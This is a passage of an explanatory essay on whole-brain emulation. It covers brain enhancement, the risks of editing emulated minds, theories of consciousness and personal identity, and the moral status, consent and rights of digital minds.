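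| Healthy adults from those studies | 0.31 | 10% |
| Healthy adults who took better intelligence tests | 0.39 | 15% |
| 18,426 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study | 0.28 | 8% |

*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* explains that better tests raise the correlation between brain size and intelligence because they take longer and measure several abilities. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) assembled the largest collection of studies so far, covering over 26,000 people, to find out why earlier estimates disagreed. By the UK Biobank figure, someone whose brain is one standard deviation (about 10%) larger than average would score about 4 IQ points higher.

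The correlation between brain size and intelligence does not show that adding neurons would raise a person's score, since good health in childhood could improve both. Men have larger brains than women on average, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain can evidently make up for size. Culture can have a larger effect than brain size or these other features. Werbos and Wack note that IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while the brain did not change biologically. If each 10% increase in brain size added 4 IQ points, a brain would have to grow by more than 70% to gain 30 points.

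Comparisons between species are equally mixed. Sotala cites evidence that brain size is related to intelligence among rats and across species. But pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as humans. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) mentions birds that use tools and recognise themselves with brains weighing less than 10 grams. *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, had a brain smaller than a chimpanzee's but made tools as advanced as those of human species with brains three times as large.

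Werbos and Wack divide mammals into four levels (rodents, primates, humans, and whales and dolphins). They argue that each has a different architecture and conclude that no group of animals reached a higher level "by adding more of the same". In humans, for example, certain large cortical neurons have far fewer ion channels of some types than the pattern in nine other species predicts, which may save energy for long-distance connections. Arold, however, describes the human brain as more or less a scaled-up primate brain. Both views could be partly right, because the number of neurons and their properties changed together, and comparing species cannot separate their effects. The case for a separate fourth level for whales and dolphins is weak, because nobody has recorded activity inside a whale's brain during complex behaviour.

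### What happened when researchers altered animals' brains

In 1999 Joe Tsien's group tested whether extra NR2B improves memory by engineering mice to make more of it. NR2B is a component of the receptors that help synapses strengthen when two neurons are active together. The "Doogie" mice were better than ordinary mice at recognising an object they had seen up to three days earlier, but the advantage was gone after a week. They were also more sensitive to pain, which Bostrom and colleagues think would have been a disadvantage in the wild.

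In 2013 Han, Nedergaard, Goldman and their colleagues gave newborn mice transplants of human cells that develop into glia. Human astrocytes, a type of glia, are much larger than those of mice, and they spread widely through the animals' brains. When the mice were adults, their synapses strengthened more readily and they learned several tasks faster, including how to escape from a maze. Mice given mouse cells did not improve, so the benefit came from the human cells and not from the surgery. An emulation that left out glia could not reproduce this effect.

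The most relevant experiments added neurons by giving animals *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that only humans have, which makes the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* summarises the results. In fetal marmosets, the gene made the cortex larger and more folded and added neurons to its upper layers. The experiment examined only fetal brains, so it could not show whether the animals would have been cleverer. Mice with the gene kept their larger cortex as adults, had more flexible memory and were less anxious. Lower anxiety could itself change how a mouse behaves in a test, so their better test results may not be due entirely to better memory.

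These results are encouraging, but they come from a few tasks in animals that grew up with the change. A developing brain can organise itself around extra cells, but an adult emulation would receive them after most of its circuits had formed.

### Why evolution has not already made the change

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) proposed testing any enhancement by asking why, if it is so beneficial, people have not already evolved to have it. They advise caution when there is no good answer, because the change may have a hidden drawback.

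"The Wisdom of Nature", by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, gives three kinds of reason why evolution might not already have given people a beneficial trait. Conditions may have changed, so that an old compromise no longer makes sense. Evolution may have been unable to produce the trait. For example, a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so natural selection could not shrink it away gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one step. Or people may value something that did not help their ancestors reproduce, such as being content with what they have.

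**Energy.** More active neurons needed more food, which was often scarce. If that was the only reason for a limit, removing it passes the test, because the energy the limit saved is known and measurable, and an emulation's owner can supply it as electricity without taking anything from the mind. Abolishing sleep does not pass on these grounds, because sleep does more than save energy.

**Skull size.** Bostrom and colleagues approve in principle of slightly more brain growth before birth or in infancy, since caesarean sections and reliable food have made it less dangerous. Neither birth nor food supply limits the size of an emulated brain. But Arold argues that many species could have found enough food for a larger brain, and that natural selection usually selects against human-like intelligence because of the social and emotional harm it brings. His argument is speculative, but if he is right,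 extra neurons might make a mind less stable even without limits on skull size or food. Long signal delays may also have limited brain size, and an emulation can avoid those.

**Working memory.** A larger working memory would presumably have helped a hunter or a toolmaker, and nothing suggests that it would have needed much extra energy. Evolution may not have produced one because hunting rewarded it less than abstract work does today, or because it could not be reached by small steps. A less welcome possibility is that it makes people slower to act or easier to distract. When plausible explanations conflict like this, Bostrom and colleagues recommend weighing the odds or collecting more evidence, which in an emulation could mean careful trials on copies.

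The test also favours fast serial computing, because evolution could not have made silicon chips. This reason holds only if neurons could not have provided the same ability another way. It is convincing for calculations that run at a billion steps a second, but less so for ordinary mental arithmetic.

Powell and Buchanan objected in 2011 that the test assumes evolution produces optimal designs, which it often does not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution only makes the test too cautious, because it would then flag harmless changes. This answers the objection for changes the test warns against. Its approvals are less reliable because they depend on correctly explaining why a trait did not evolve, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that there may have been more than one sufficient reason.

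### Copying without understanding

People can copy a brain without understanding it, but to redesign it they need to know what a circuit does and which other circuits rely on it. A redesign is also harder to check. Researchers can compare a copy with recordings of the original, but a redesigned brain is supposed to behave differently, so a difference could mean improvement or damage.

As an example of what understanding makes possible, Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Programmers could replace the old algorithms because they knew exactly what problem the program had to solve, but nobody has an equally exact description of what a piece of cortex has to do.

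Trial and error can replace only some of this knowledge. If researchers had 1,000 promising edits, they could test each one alone, but any two might interfere with each other, and there would be about 500,000 pairs to test. At $2.4 million a test, that would cost about $1.2 trillion.

The first emulations would help people understand the brain by letting researchers record every neuron, silence any of them and repeat an experiment from the same starting state. Sotala describes minds that use each improvement to find the next. An emulated neuroscientist might eventually do this, but the first useful edits would probably come slowly, because the neuroscientist would start with no better theory of the brain than anyone else.

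### Partial emulations and the development of AI

Some people who worry about AI think that trying to close this gap in understanding is dangerous. Before laboratories can emulate a complete human brain, they will build partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron learns over several days, or a working piece of cortex. AI companies could use these discoveries without copying anyone's brain. The critics therefore expect brain research to make AI more powerful long before it produces a mind with human values. If a project stalled just short of a complete emulation, it would have increased the danger without providing any of the benefit.

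One reply is that a project could copy the brain without trying to extract its principles. Critics answer that researchers need those principles to fill gaps in their data, and that a method able to copy a whole brain could copy a useful part of it sooner. They also don't think a project that needs many specialists over many years could be kept secret. Leaving out long-term learning would keep the most valuable discoveries from AI companies, but the emulation could not form lasting memories. Mapping the brain's connections is easier to defend because a wiring map alone does not show how a brain learns, and some critics of emulation research accept it.

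The argument is weaker now that AI has become highly capable while borrowing little from detailed brain models. A partial emulation may add less to the risk than it once would have. The concern is still reasonable, because people learn many things from far less data than AI models need, and a company that discovered how they do it could gain a great deal. One company, Flourish, reportedly has $500 million in funding and hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm".

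The critics also warn against using machine learning to fill the gaps in an emulation, because a learning rule trained only to work well could gradually make the copied mind less human.

### Edits that change what a person wants

Even in an accurate emulation, an edit could unintentionally change someone's values. The mice with the human gene became less anxious, and their memory became more flexible. Similarly, an edit that helped a person concentrate might make them care less about interruptions from their children, and tests of memory or reasoning would not reveal the change.

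The edited person might not notice either, because they would judge the change by their new values. In an extreme case described by Sotala, an upload escapes its distress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they will always be alive. The upload would then feel no need to reverse the edit. Researchers call this wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to achieve its goals when it does not.

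Sotala suggests that a mind might try to prove mathematically that an edit leaves its goals unchanged. This could work for a designed program whose goals are written explicitly, but a brain's values are spread across its synapses, and nobody knows how to write them in a form that a proof could use.

A more practical check is to have unedited copies of the same person question the edited copy, watch how it treats people in staged situations, and decide whether to keep the change. The unedited copies would have to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version, because a hundred changes that are each too small to notice could add up to a different character. Even if an enhanced emulation kept its original values, it might not be safe to trust with power, because ordinary human values include self-interest.

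Some disagreements would remain hard to interpret. Suppose an edited copy understands economics better than the original and now opposes a policy the original supports. The copy may have found a flaw in the policy, or it may have stopped caring about the people the policy protects. The original would have to judge which, and might not be able to follow the copy's reasons.

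## Whether an emulated and altered brain would be conscious and have moral status

Testing an edit on 400 copies of one person, or deleting a copy after an hour's work, does the copies no harm if emulations feel nothing, but could be a grave wrong if they feel what people feel.

Whether an emulation is conscious, whether it is the same person as the original, and whether it has moral status are separate questions that are easy to confuse. An emulation is conscious if it feels like something to be that emulation. It is the same person as the original if the original survives as the emulation. It has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, not only for the sake of its owner or relatives. A copy might be conscious and deserve protection even if the original person died on the operating table.

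No instrument can detect consciousness directly, and asking the emulation would not help much. An accurate copy of a brain would say it is conscious because the original would have said so, whether or not the copy feels anything.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives the best-known argument that a faithful emulation would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts, each of which responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did. The argument has six steps:

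1. Such parts are possible, because a computer can calculate what any neuron will do.
2. The person behaves in the same way throughout and keeps saying that they are conscious.
3. By the end, consciousness has either vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because then a single neuron, or a piece of one, would make the difference between full experience and none.
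5. It is also unlikely to fade. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. They would be badly wrong about their own experience, although nothing in their reasoning had broken down.
6. Consciousness therefore probably stays, and the all-silicon brain is conscious.

A related thought experiment, "dancing qualia", concerns the kind of experience the silicon brain would have. Suppose a switch passes control of a body back and forth between a living brain and its silicon duplicate. If the two saw colours differently, the person's experience would change each time, yet the person would never notice. Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever their material, a view philosophers call functionalism.

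Critics reject different steps of the argument, and *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, reviews their objections. Ned Block thinks the argument assumes its own conclusion. If consciousness depends on biology, experience would change as silicon replaced tissue, and the person might well not notice, since people often overlook large changes in what they see. But overlooking a change between two moments is a smaller mistake than being wrong about whether one is seeing colour now. Some patients whose visual cortex no longer works do insist that they can see, so people can be that wrong about their own experience. Those patients have damaged brains, however, while everything in Chalmers's example works normally. Step 5 is therefore plausible but not certain.

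Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao dispute step 1. Neurons respond to their own metabolism, to electric fields and to chemicals that drift between cells. Cao's example is nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes freely through membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. If silicon parts cannot match living ones, the person's behaviour would change during the replacement, and consciousness might change with it. Seth adds that imagining an impossible replacement reveals little about the real world.

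A whole-brain emulation avoids part of this difficulty, because no silicon part has to work beside living tissue. The program can calculate the spread of nitric oxide. But a program that leaves the gas out is not the exact duplicate that Chalmers's argument requires. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that a perfect copy would be conscious than that a simplified one would be.

An edited emulation is not an exact duplicate of anyone. If the unedited copy is conscious, a small edit that imitates a drug probably leaves it conscious, just as the drug leaves a person conscious. This reasoning is much less useful for a brain with an entirely new architecture.

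### Whether the internal wiring matters

Functionalists disagree about how much of the brain's organisation a conscious machine must share. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a robot run by a gigantic spreadsheet. For every possible state of the robot's senses, the spreadsheet lists a movement and the number of the next sheet to open. With the right entries, the robot would behave exactly like a particular person.

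On the most widely held view, which Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism, this robot need not have a mind, because its internal processing is nothing like a brain's. On input-output functionalism, which Pelczar defends in a modified form, any system has a mind if it links inputs to outputs as a brain does.

This disagreement matches the distinction between emulation and simulation. Mainstream functionalists have reason to think an emulation is conscious, but that reason doesn't apply to every simulation. Suppose someone running an emulated person tries to save electricity by replacing them with a smaller network trained to imitate them. An input-output functionalist would expect a perfect imitation to be conscious too, but a mainstream functionalist would worry that it only behaves like the person and isn't conscious.

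### Whether a mind needs a living body's energy

Functionalism implies that minds are substrate-independent, meaning that the same mind could run on different materials. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that processing information takes energy, and that the amount depends on the material. An organism that thinks too slowly or needs too much food does not survive, so energy has helped determine which kinds of mind exist. Thagard also doubts Chalmers's gradual replacement, because chips are larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, work at different speeds, and run on electricity instead of glucose. He compares the chips to mechanical hearts, which surgeons first implanted permanently in 1982 but still use mainly as temporary replacements.

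A functionalist can reply that the material determines how much energy a computation uses and how long it takes, but not which computation it is. An emulation that draws 22 megawatts is not less conscious for that reason than a brain that draws 20 watts. If enough power is available, Thagard's objection loses most of its force. It keeps some force against very detailed models, since nobody could supply the terawatts they would need on present hardware. This power requirement is a reason to doubt that such an emulation will ever run, but it gives no reason to doubt that the emulation would have experiences if it did.

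Seth gives energy a more fundamental role. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them are. He starts from the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and that people experience its best guess about the causes of that input. Many of these predictions are about the body, including its heartbeat and chemistry, and help regulate it to keep it alive. On this account, emotions are the experience of that regulation.

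To stay alive, a neuron constantly rebuilds itself from its own materials, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Some of its spikes may prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals instead of sending a message. Seth therefore sees no clear boundary between a program that the brain runs and the living matter that runs it.

If Seth is right, removing a brain's energy limits could remove the basis of its consciousness. An emulation without ATP has no metabolism to maintain, and adding ATP as a variable, as Jaras and colleagues did, would not give it one. If the variable fell to zero, the emulated neuron would stop firing, but nothing would die. Seth compares this to a simulated storm, which does not make anything wet.

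Chalmers accepts that simulated rain is not wet but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. The dispute is about whether consciousness is more like the rain or the computer. Seth notes that every known conscious being is alive, which fits his view. But they all have nervous systems too, so we cannot tell from this whether consciousness depends on life or on the organisation of the brain. A functionalist can also accept that emotions come from regulating a body and give the emulation a virtual body to regulate. Seth admits that his case may be "wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

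He also draws on an argument close to Chirimuuta's, that a brain running on 20 watts probably lacks the energy for the constant error correction that lets computers move a program between machines. This is a good explanation of why evolution never produced portable minds, but it does not rule out that a machine with a million times the power could reproduce what the tissue does.

### Whether the hardware decides

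According to integrated information theory, a system's consciousness depends on its physical network of causes and effects, and on how far that network forms a whole that its parts cannot account for separately. On this theory, a network with the right kind of physical feedback loops has some consciousness, whether its parts are neurons or silicon, while a network in which signals travel only forwards has none.

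The theory applies to the physical circuits, not to the program. An ordinary processor uses the same circuits to emulate a brain as to calculate a payroll, so a perfect emulation running on such processors might have almost no consciousness. The same brain on neuromorphic hardware might have a great deal, if each neuron had its own circuit and the circuits were connected as the brain's neurons are. The energy supply does not in itself affect consciousness.

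Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, reject integrated information theory because it allows a system to have any amount of consciousness regardless of what its mind can do. They think a good theory should help explain why people believe and say that they are conscious. An emulation on ordinary chips would say it was conscious for the same reasons as the original person, yet according to the theory it would be wrong. A defender could answer that explaining what people say about experience is different from explaining experience.

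| View | Faithful emulation on ordinary chips | Effect of leaving out metabolism |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream functionalism | Conscious | None, unless it changes how the neurons work together |
| Input-output functionalism | Conscious | None, unless it changes what the brain does |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not conscious | Removes something consciousness needs |
| Integrated information theory | Little or no consciousness | None in itself; the physical circuits matter |

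No experiment can yet show which of these views is correct. The replacement argument is strong enough that nobody should assume an accurate emulation feels nothing, but it is far from proving that one would be conscious.

### Whether the copy is the same person

A conscious copy need not be the original person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences, but if someone kills Chalmers, the twin's survival does not save him.

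Philosophers give several accounts of what a person's survival requires. Biological views require the person's brain or body to survive, so no upload is the original. Psychological views require memories and other mental states to continue in the right way, which an upload might achieve. The "closest continuer" view holds that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely. An upload would qualify if the scan destroyed the brain, but not if the scan left the original person alive.

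Chalmers bases his argument against survival on that last case. Suppose a laboratory uploads Dave without harming him. Most people would say the man with Dave's body is Dave and the upload is only a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the body could turn the copy into Dave. A closest-continuer theorist accepts this odd result. Another reply, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that Dave has split in two. Neither successor is identical to him, but he survives as both in the way that matters.

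Chalmers argues for the opposite conclusion by imagining replacing 1% of Dave's brain with silicon every month. After 100 months no tissue is left, but no single month seems to be the one in which Dave died. If he survives replacement over years, he should also survive it over hours or minutes, and perhaps all at once. Critics can answer that the intermediate stages matter, because replacing a ship's planks over many years preserves the ship, while building a replica from scratch does not.

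Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it. He considers gradual replacement the safest method. The methods now under development scan a dead brain and start the copy later, so they resemble the case he doubts most. Running several copies at once is also a problem for the view that a person survives as their closest continuer, because two copies that start together continue the person equally closely.

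Philosophers are also divided. Chalmers reports that 34% of the 931 respondents to the 2009 survey Shulman cited favoured a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. The two groups disagreed sharply about whether a person would survive the duplicating machine.

| Respondents' view of identity | Person survives | Person dies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
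| All respondents | 38% | 31% |

The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with 1,785 philosophers and asked some of them whether uploading is survival or death. About 54% chose death and 27% survival, so philosophers are more doubtful that a person survives uploading than that a person survives duplication.

A psychological view offers hope only if the copy keeps the person's memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that an emulation made from an animal's preserved brain could in theory reproduce behaviour that depended on its long-term memories. The median estimate was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's brain cells. Estimates of the chance that anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain clustered around 10% and 75%, so a median near 40% partly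 hides a disagreement.

Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists who received the survey responded, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to finish it. The respondents' median estimate for the first human emulation was 2125, much later than the "few decades" given in the Allen Institute's overview.

### How much change a person survives

Giving an emulation more electricity or running it faster need not alter its memories or character, so neither adds to the doubt about whether the original person has survived. Redesigning the mind does add to that doubt, though Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete change of mental architecture if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage.

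This standard allows a lot of change. An adult remembers little of being five, yet an unbroken chain of memories and intentions connects the adult to the child. An emulation could likewise change in small steps until it shares no memories, values or habits with the original. Someone who wants to survive to see their grandchildren grow up needs a future self who still remembers and loves those grandchildren, which an unbroken chain does not guarantee. If Parfit is right that survival can matter without strict identity, people may do better to ask how much of what they care about will remain than to look for the exact point at which they cease to exist.

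Changes that seem gradual to an emulation could also seem sudden to other people. An emulation running at 1,000 times the speed of a biological brain could spend a subjective century adjusting to a series of edits while its family waited five weeks. It might feel that it had grown, even if it seemed like a stranger to its family.

Whether a person would survive heavy editing of their emulated brain affects what they have reason to choose for themselves, but it doesn't settle how others should treat the edited mind. That mind may still be someone, even if the original person is gone.

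### Flawed copies and emulated animals

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. Bostrom and Shulman likewise propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Seth could accept this principle and still deny that an emulation qualifies, because he doubts it would have the same experience. Some philosophers think that having goals and acting on them can be enough for moral status, in which case an emulation might have moral status even if it felt nothing.

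Seth warns that conscious machines could suffer on a huge scale without anyone recognising it. He also warns that caring about machines that feel nothing would take attention and resources from people and animals who need them.

Laboratories will face this uncertainty with animals first. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the living one and treat it accordingly. If a test is too cruel for a mouse, it is also too cruel for an emulated mouse. Researchers could still do useful experiments under this principle because they can block an emulated mouse's pain signals completely, and experiments on emulations could spare living animals.

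Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. If so, a laboratory that repeats a painful test a thousand times from one saved state causes a thousand episodes of pain, even if the runs are identical and the emulation remembers none of the earlier ones.

The first human emulations could have brain damage from flawed scans. Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people would have a duty to care for them. In a passage BioEdge quotes, he argues that if it would be wrong to let a biological patient in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. A project could end up with many "patients" who use expensive hardware, have no realistic prospect of a cure and teach researchers nothing new.

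Pausing such a patient would stop any suffering and preserve the chance of a later repair. Storage would cost about $50,000 a month at the price given earlier, far less than running the emulation. But if nobody ever restarts the patient, the pause has the same result as death. A project that plans to pause such patients should therefore have money set aside to store and repair them before the project begins.

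### Consent to copying, editing and pausing

Scanning a living person would probably kill them, and Live Science compares it to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Scanning after death avoids that problem, but the brain may deteriorate before the scan.

A person who agrees to a scan also makes a decision for the copy. The copy will remember agreeing, but it may find emulated life nothing like what it expected. If it has moral status, it needs the right to change its mind. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent.

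They add that consent is not enough. One unusually compliant person could agree to unlimited copying and become a vast exploited workforce whose members had all consented. An engineer could also edit a mind so that it approved of its own misery. Consent to an edit therefore counts most when the person gives it beforehand, with a clear account of what might change. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because the edit may have produced it.

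A paused emulation cannot ask anyone to restart it. It feels nothing during the pause, but it can lose its job, its friends and years of its children's lives. An agreement to pause should therefore include a restart date and name someone outside the company running the emulation who can enforce it. Gizmodo raises the related question of "time-rate rights", such as whether an emulation is entitled to run at normal human speed so it can take part in ordinary society.

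These protections would be hard to enforce because the abuse could happen invisibly inside a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman compare stealing a digital mind to kidnapping and call for something like child protection services. They suggest digital inspectors that could examine a machine completely, report any crime and then delete their own memories of everything else.

### Whether a minute at high speed counts as a thousand

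At 1,000 times life speed, a minute of clock time contains 1,000 subjective minutes. Bostrom and Shulman think that all of them count, because running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. The total amount of experience is then

number of copies × clock time × speed-up factor

A functionalist has a strong reason to accept this. Suppose two copies go through the same hour of pain, one at normal human speed and the other in 3.6 seconds. They pass through the same states and form the same memories, so it would be strange to say that the faster copy had hardly suffered. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on physical processes unfolding in real time, such as electric fields, could reject the formula, but would also have reason to doubt that the emulation is conscious at all.

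If the formula is right, small lapses can do great harm. An operator who leaves an emulation running at this speed in an empty virtual room for eight hours overnight has put it in solitary confinement for 11 months. Prison sentences, working hours and waiting times for medical help would need limits measured in subjective time.

But the formula measures only the amount of experience. A hundred copies that run for an hour at 1,000 times biological speed have as many subjective hours as 100,000 copies that run for an hour at biological speed. If the operator deletes everyone afterwards, the first plan involves 100 deaths, each after about six subjective weeks, and the second involves 100,000, each after an hour. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that dying so early, when a long life was possible, might give such minds an especially strong claim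 to more time.

They also argue that digital minds could have strong claims to resources because they might gain more from them than humans would. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would be hard to justify giving it to the human. On present hardware, the comparison favors humans, because the $19 million that would power one emulation for a year could instead give 950 people $20,000 each.

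Redesigning an emulation could strengthen its moral claim to resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. An engineer might correct this imbalance and produce a mind that gets far more happiness from each hour of computing. If resources should go wherever they do the most good, such minds could have a claim to nearly all of them. Many people would take this conclusion as a reason to doubt that resources should be allocated that way.

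### Equal rights for minds that can multiply

Suppose a government divides $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, who get $10,000 each. If 900 million emulations appear and have the same right to a share, everyone's share falls to $1,000. An emulation on very cheap hardware might live on that, but most humans could not. The emulations could also outvote the humans nine to one, and a rich candidate could win an election by paying for enough copies of a loyal supporter. The world's present AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations, so this problem would arise only if hardware became much cheaper.

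Governments could keep the old rules by denying emulations equal rights. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. Different treatment may be fair for digital minds with very different needs, but this hardly applies to emulations, the digital minds most like people.

Shulman and Bostrom prefer to ask what rules humans would accept if they could multiply as easily as emulations. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit births or require parents to set aside enough money for each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Applying the same rules to emulations would not discriminate against them for being digital.

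They also suggest a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of a hugely richer economy and digital minds get the rest, which could leave both groups close to their best outcome. This agreement would be difficult to keep once humans are a tiny minority. People could create digital minds that want to uphold it, but this brings back the problem of engineered consent.

Sharing a vote is fair when the copies have just separated and still agree about almost everything. It becomes less fair as they turn into different people, so the law would need to define when a copy gets its own vote. If the law required eighteen years of separate life, which might seem reasonable, a copy running at 1,000 times the speed of a biological brain would meet the requirement in less than a week.
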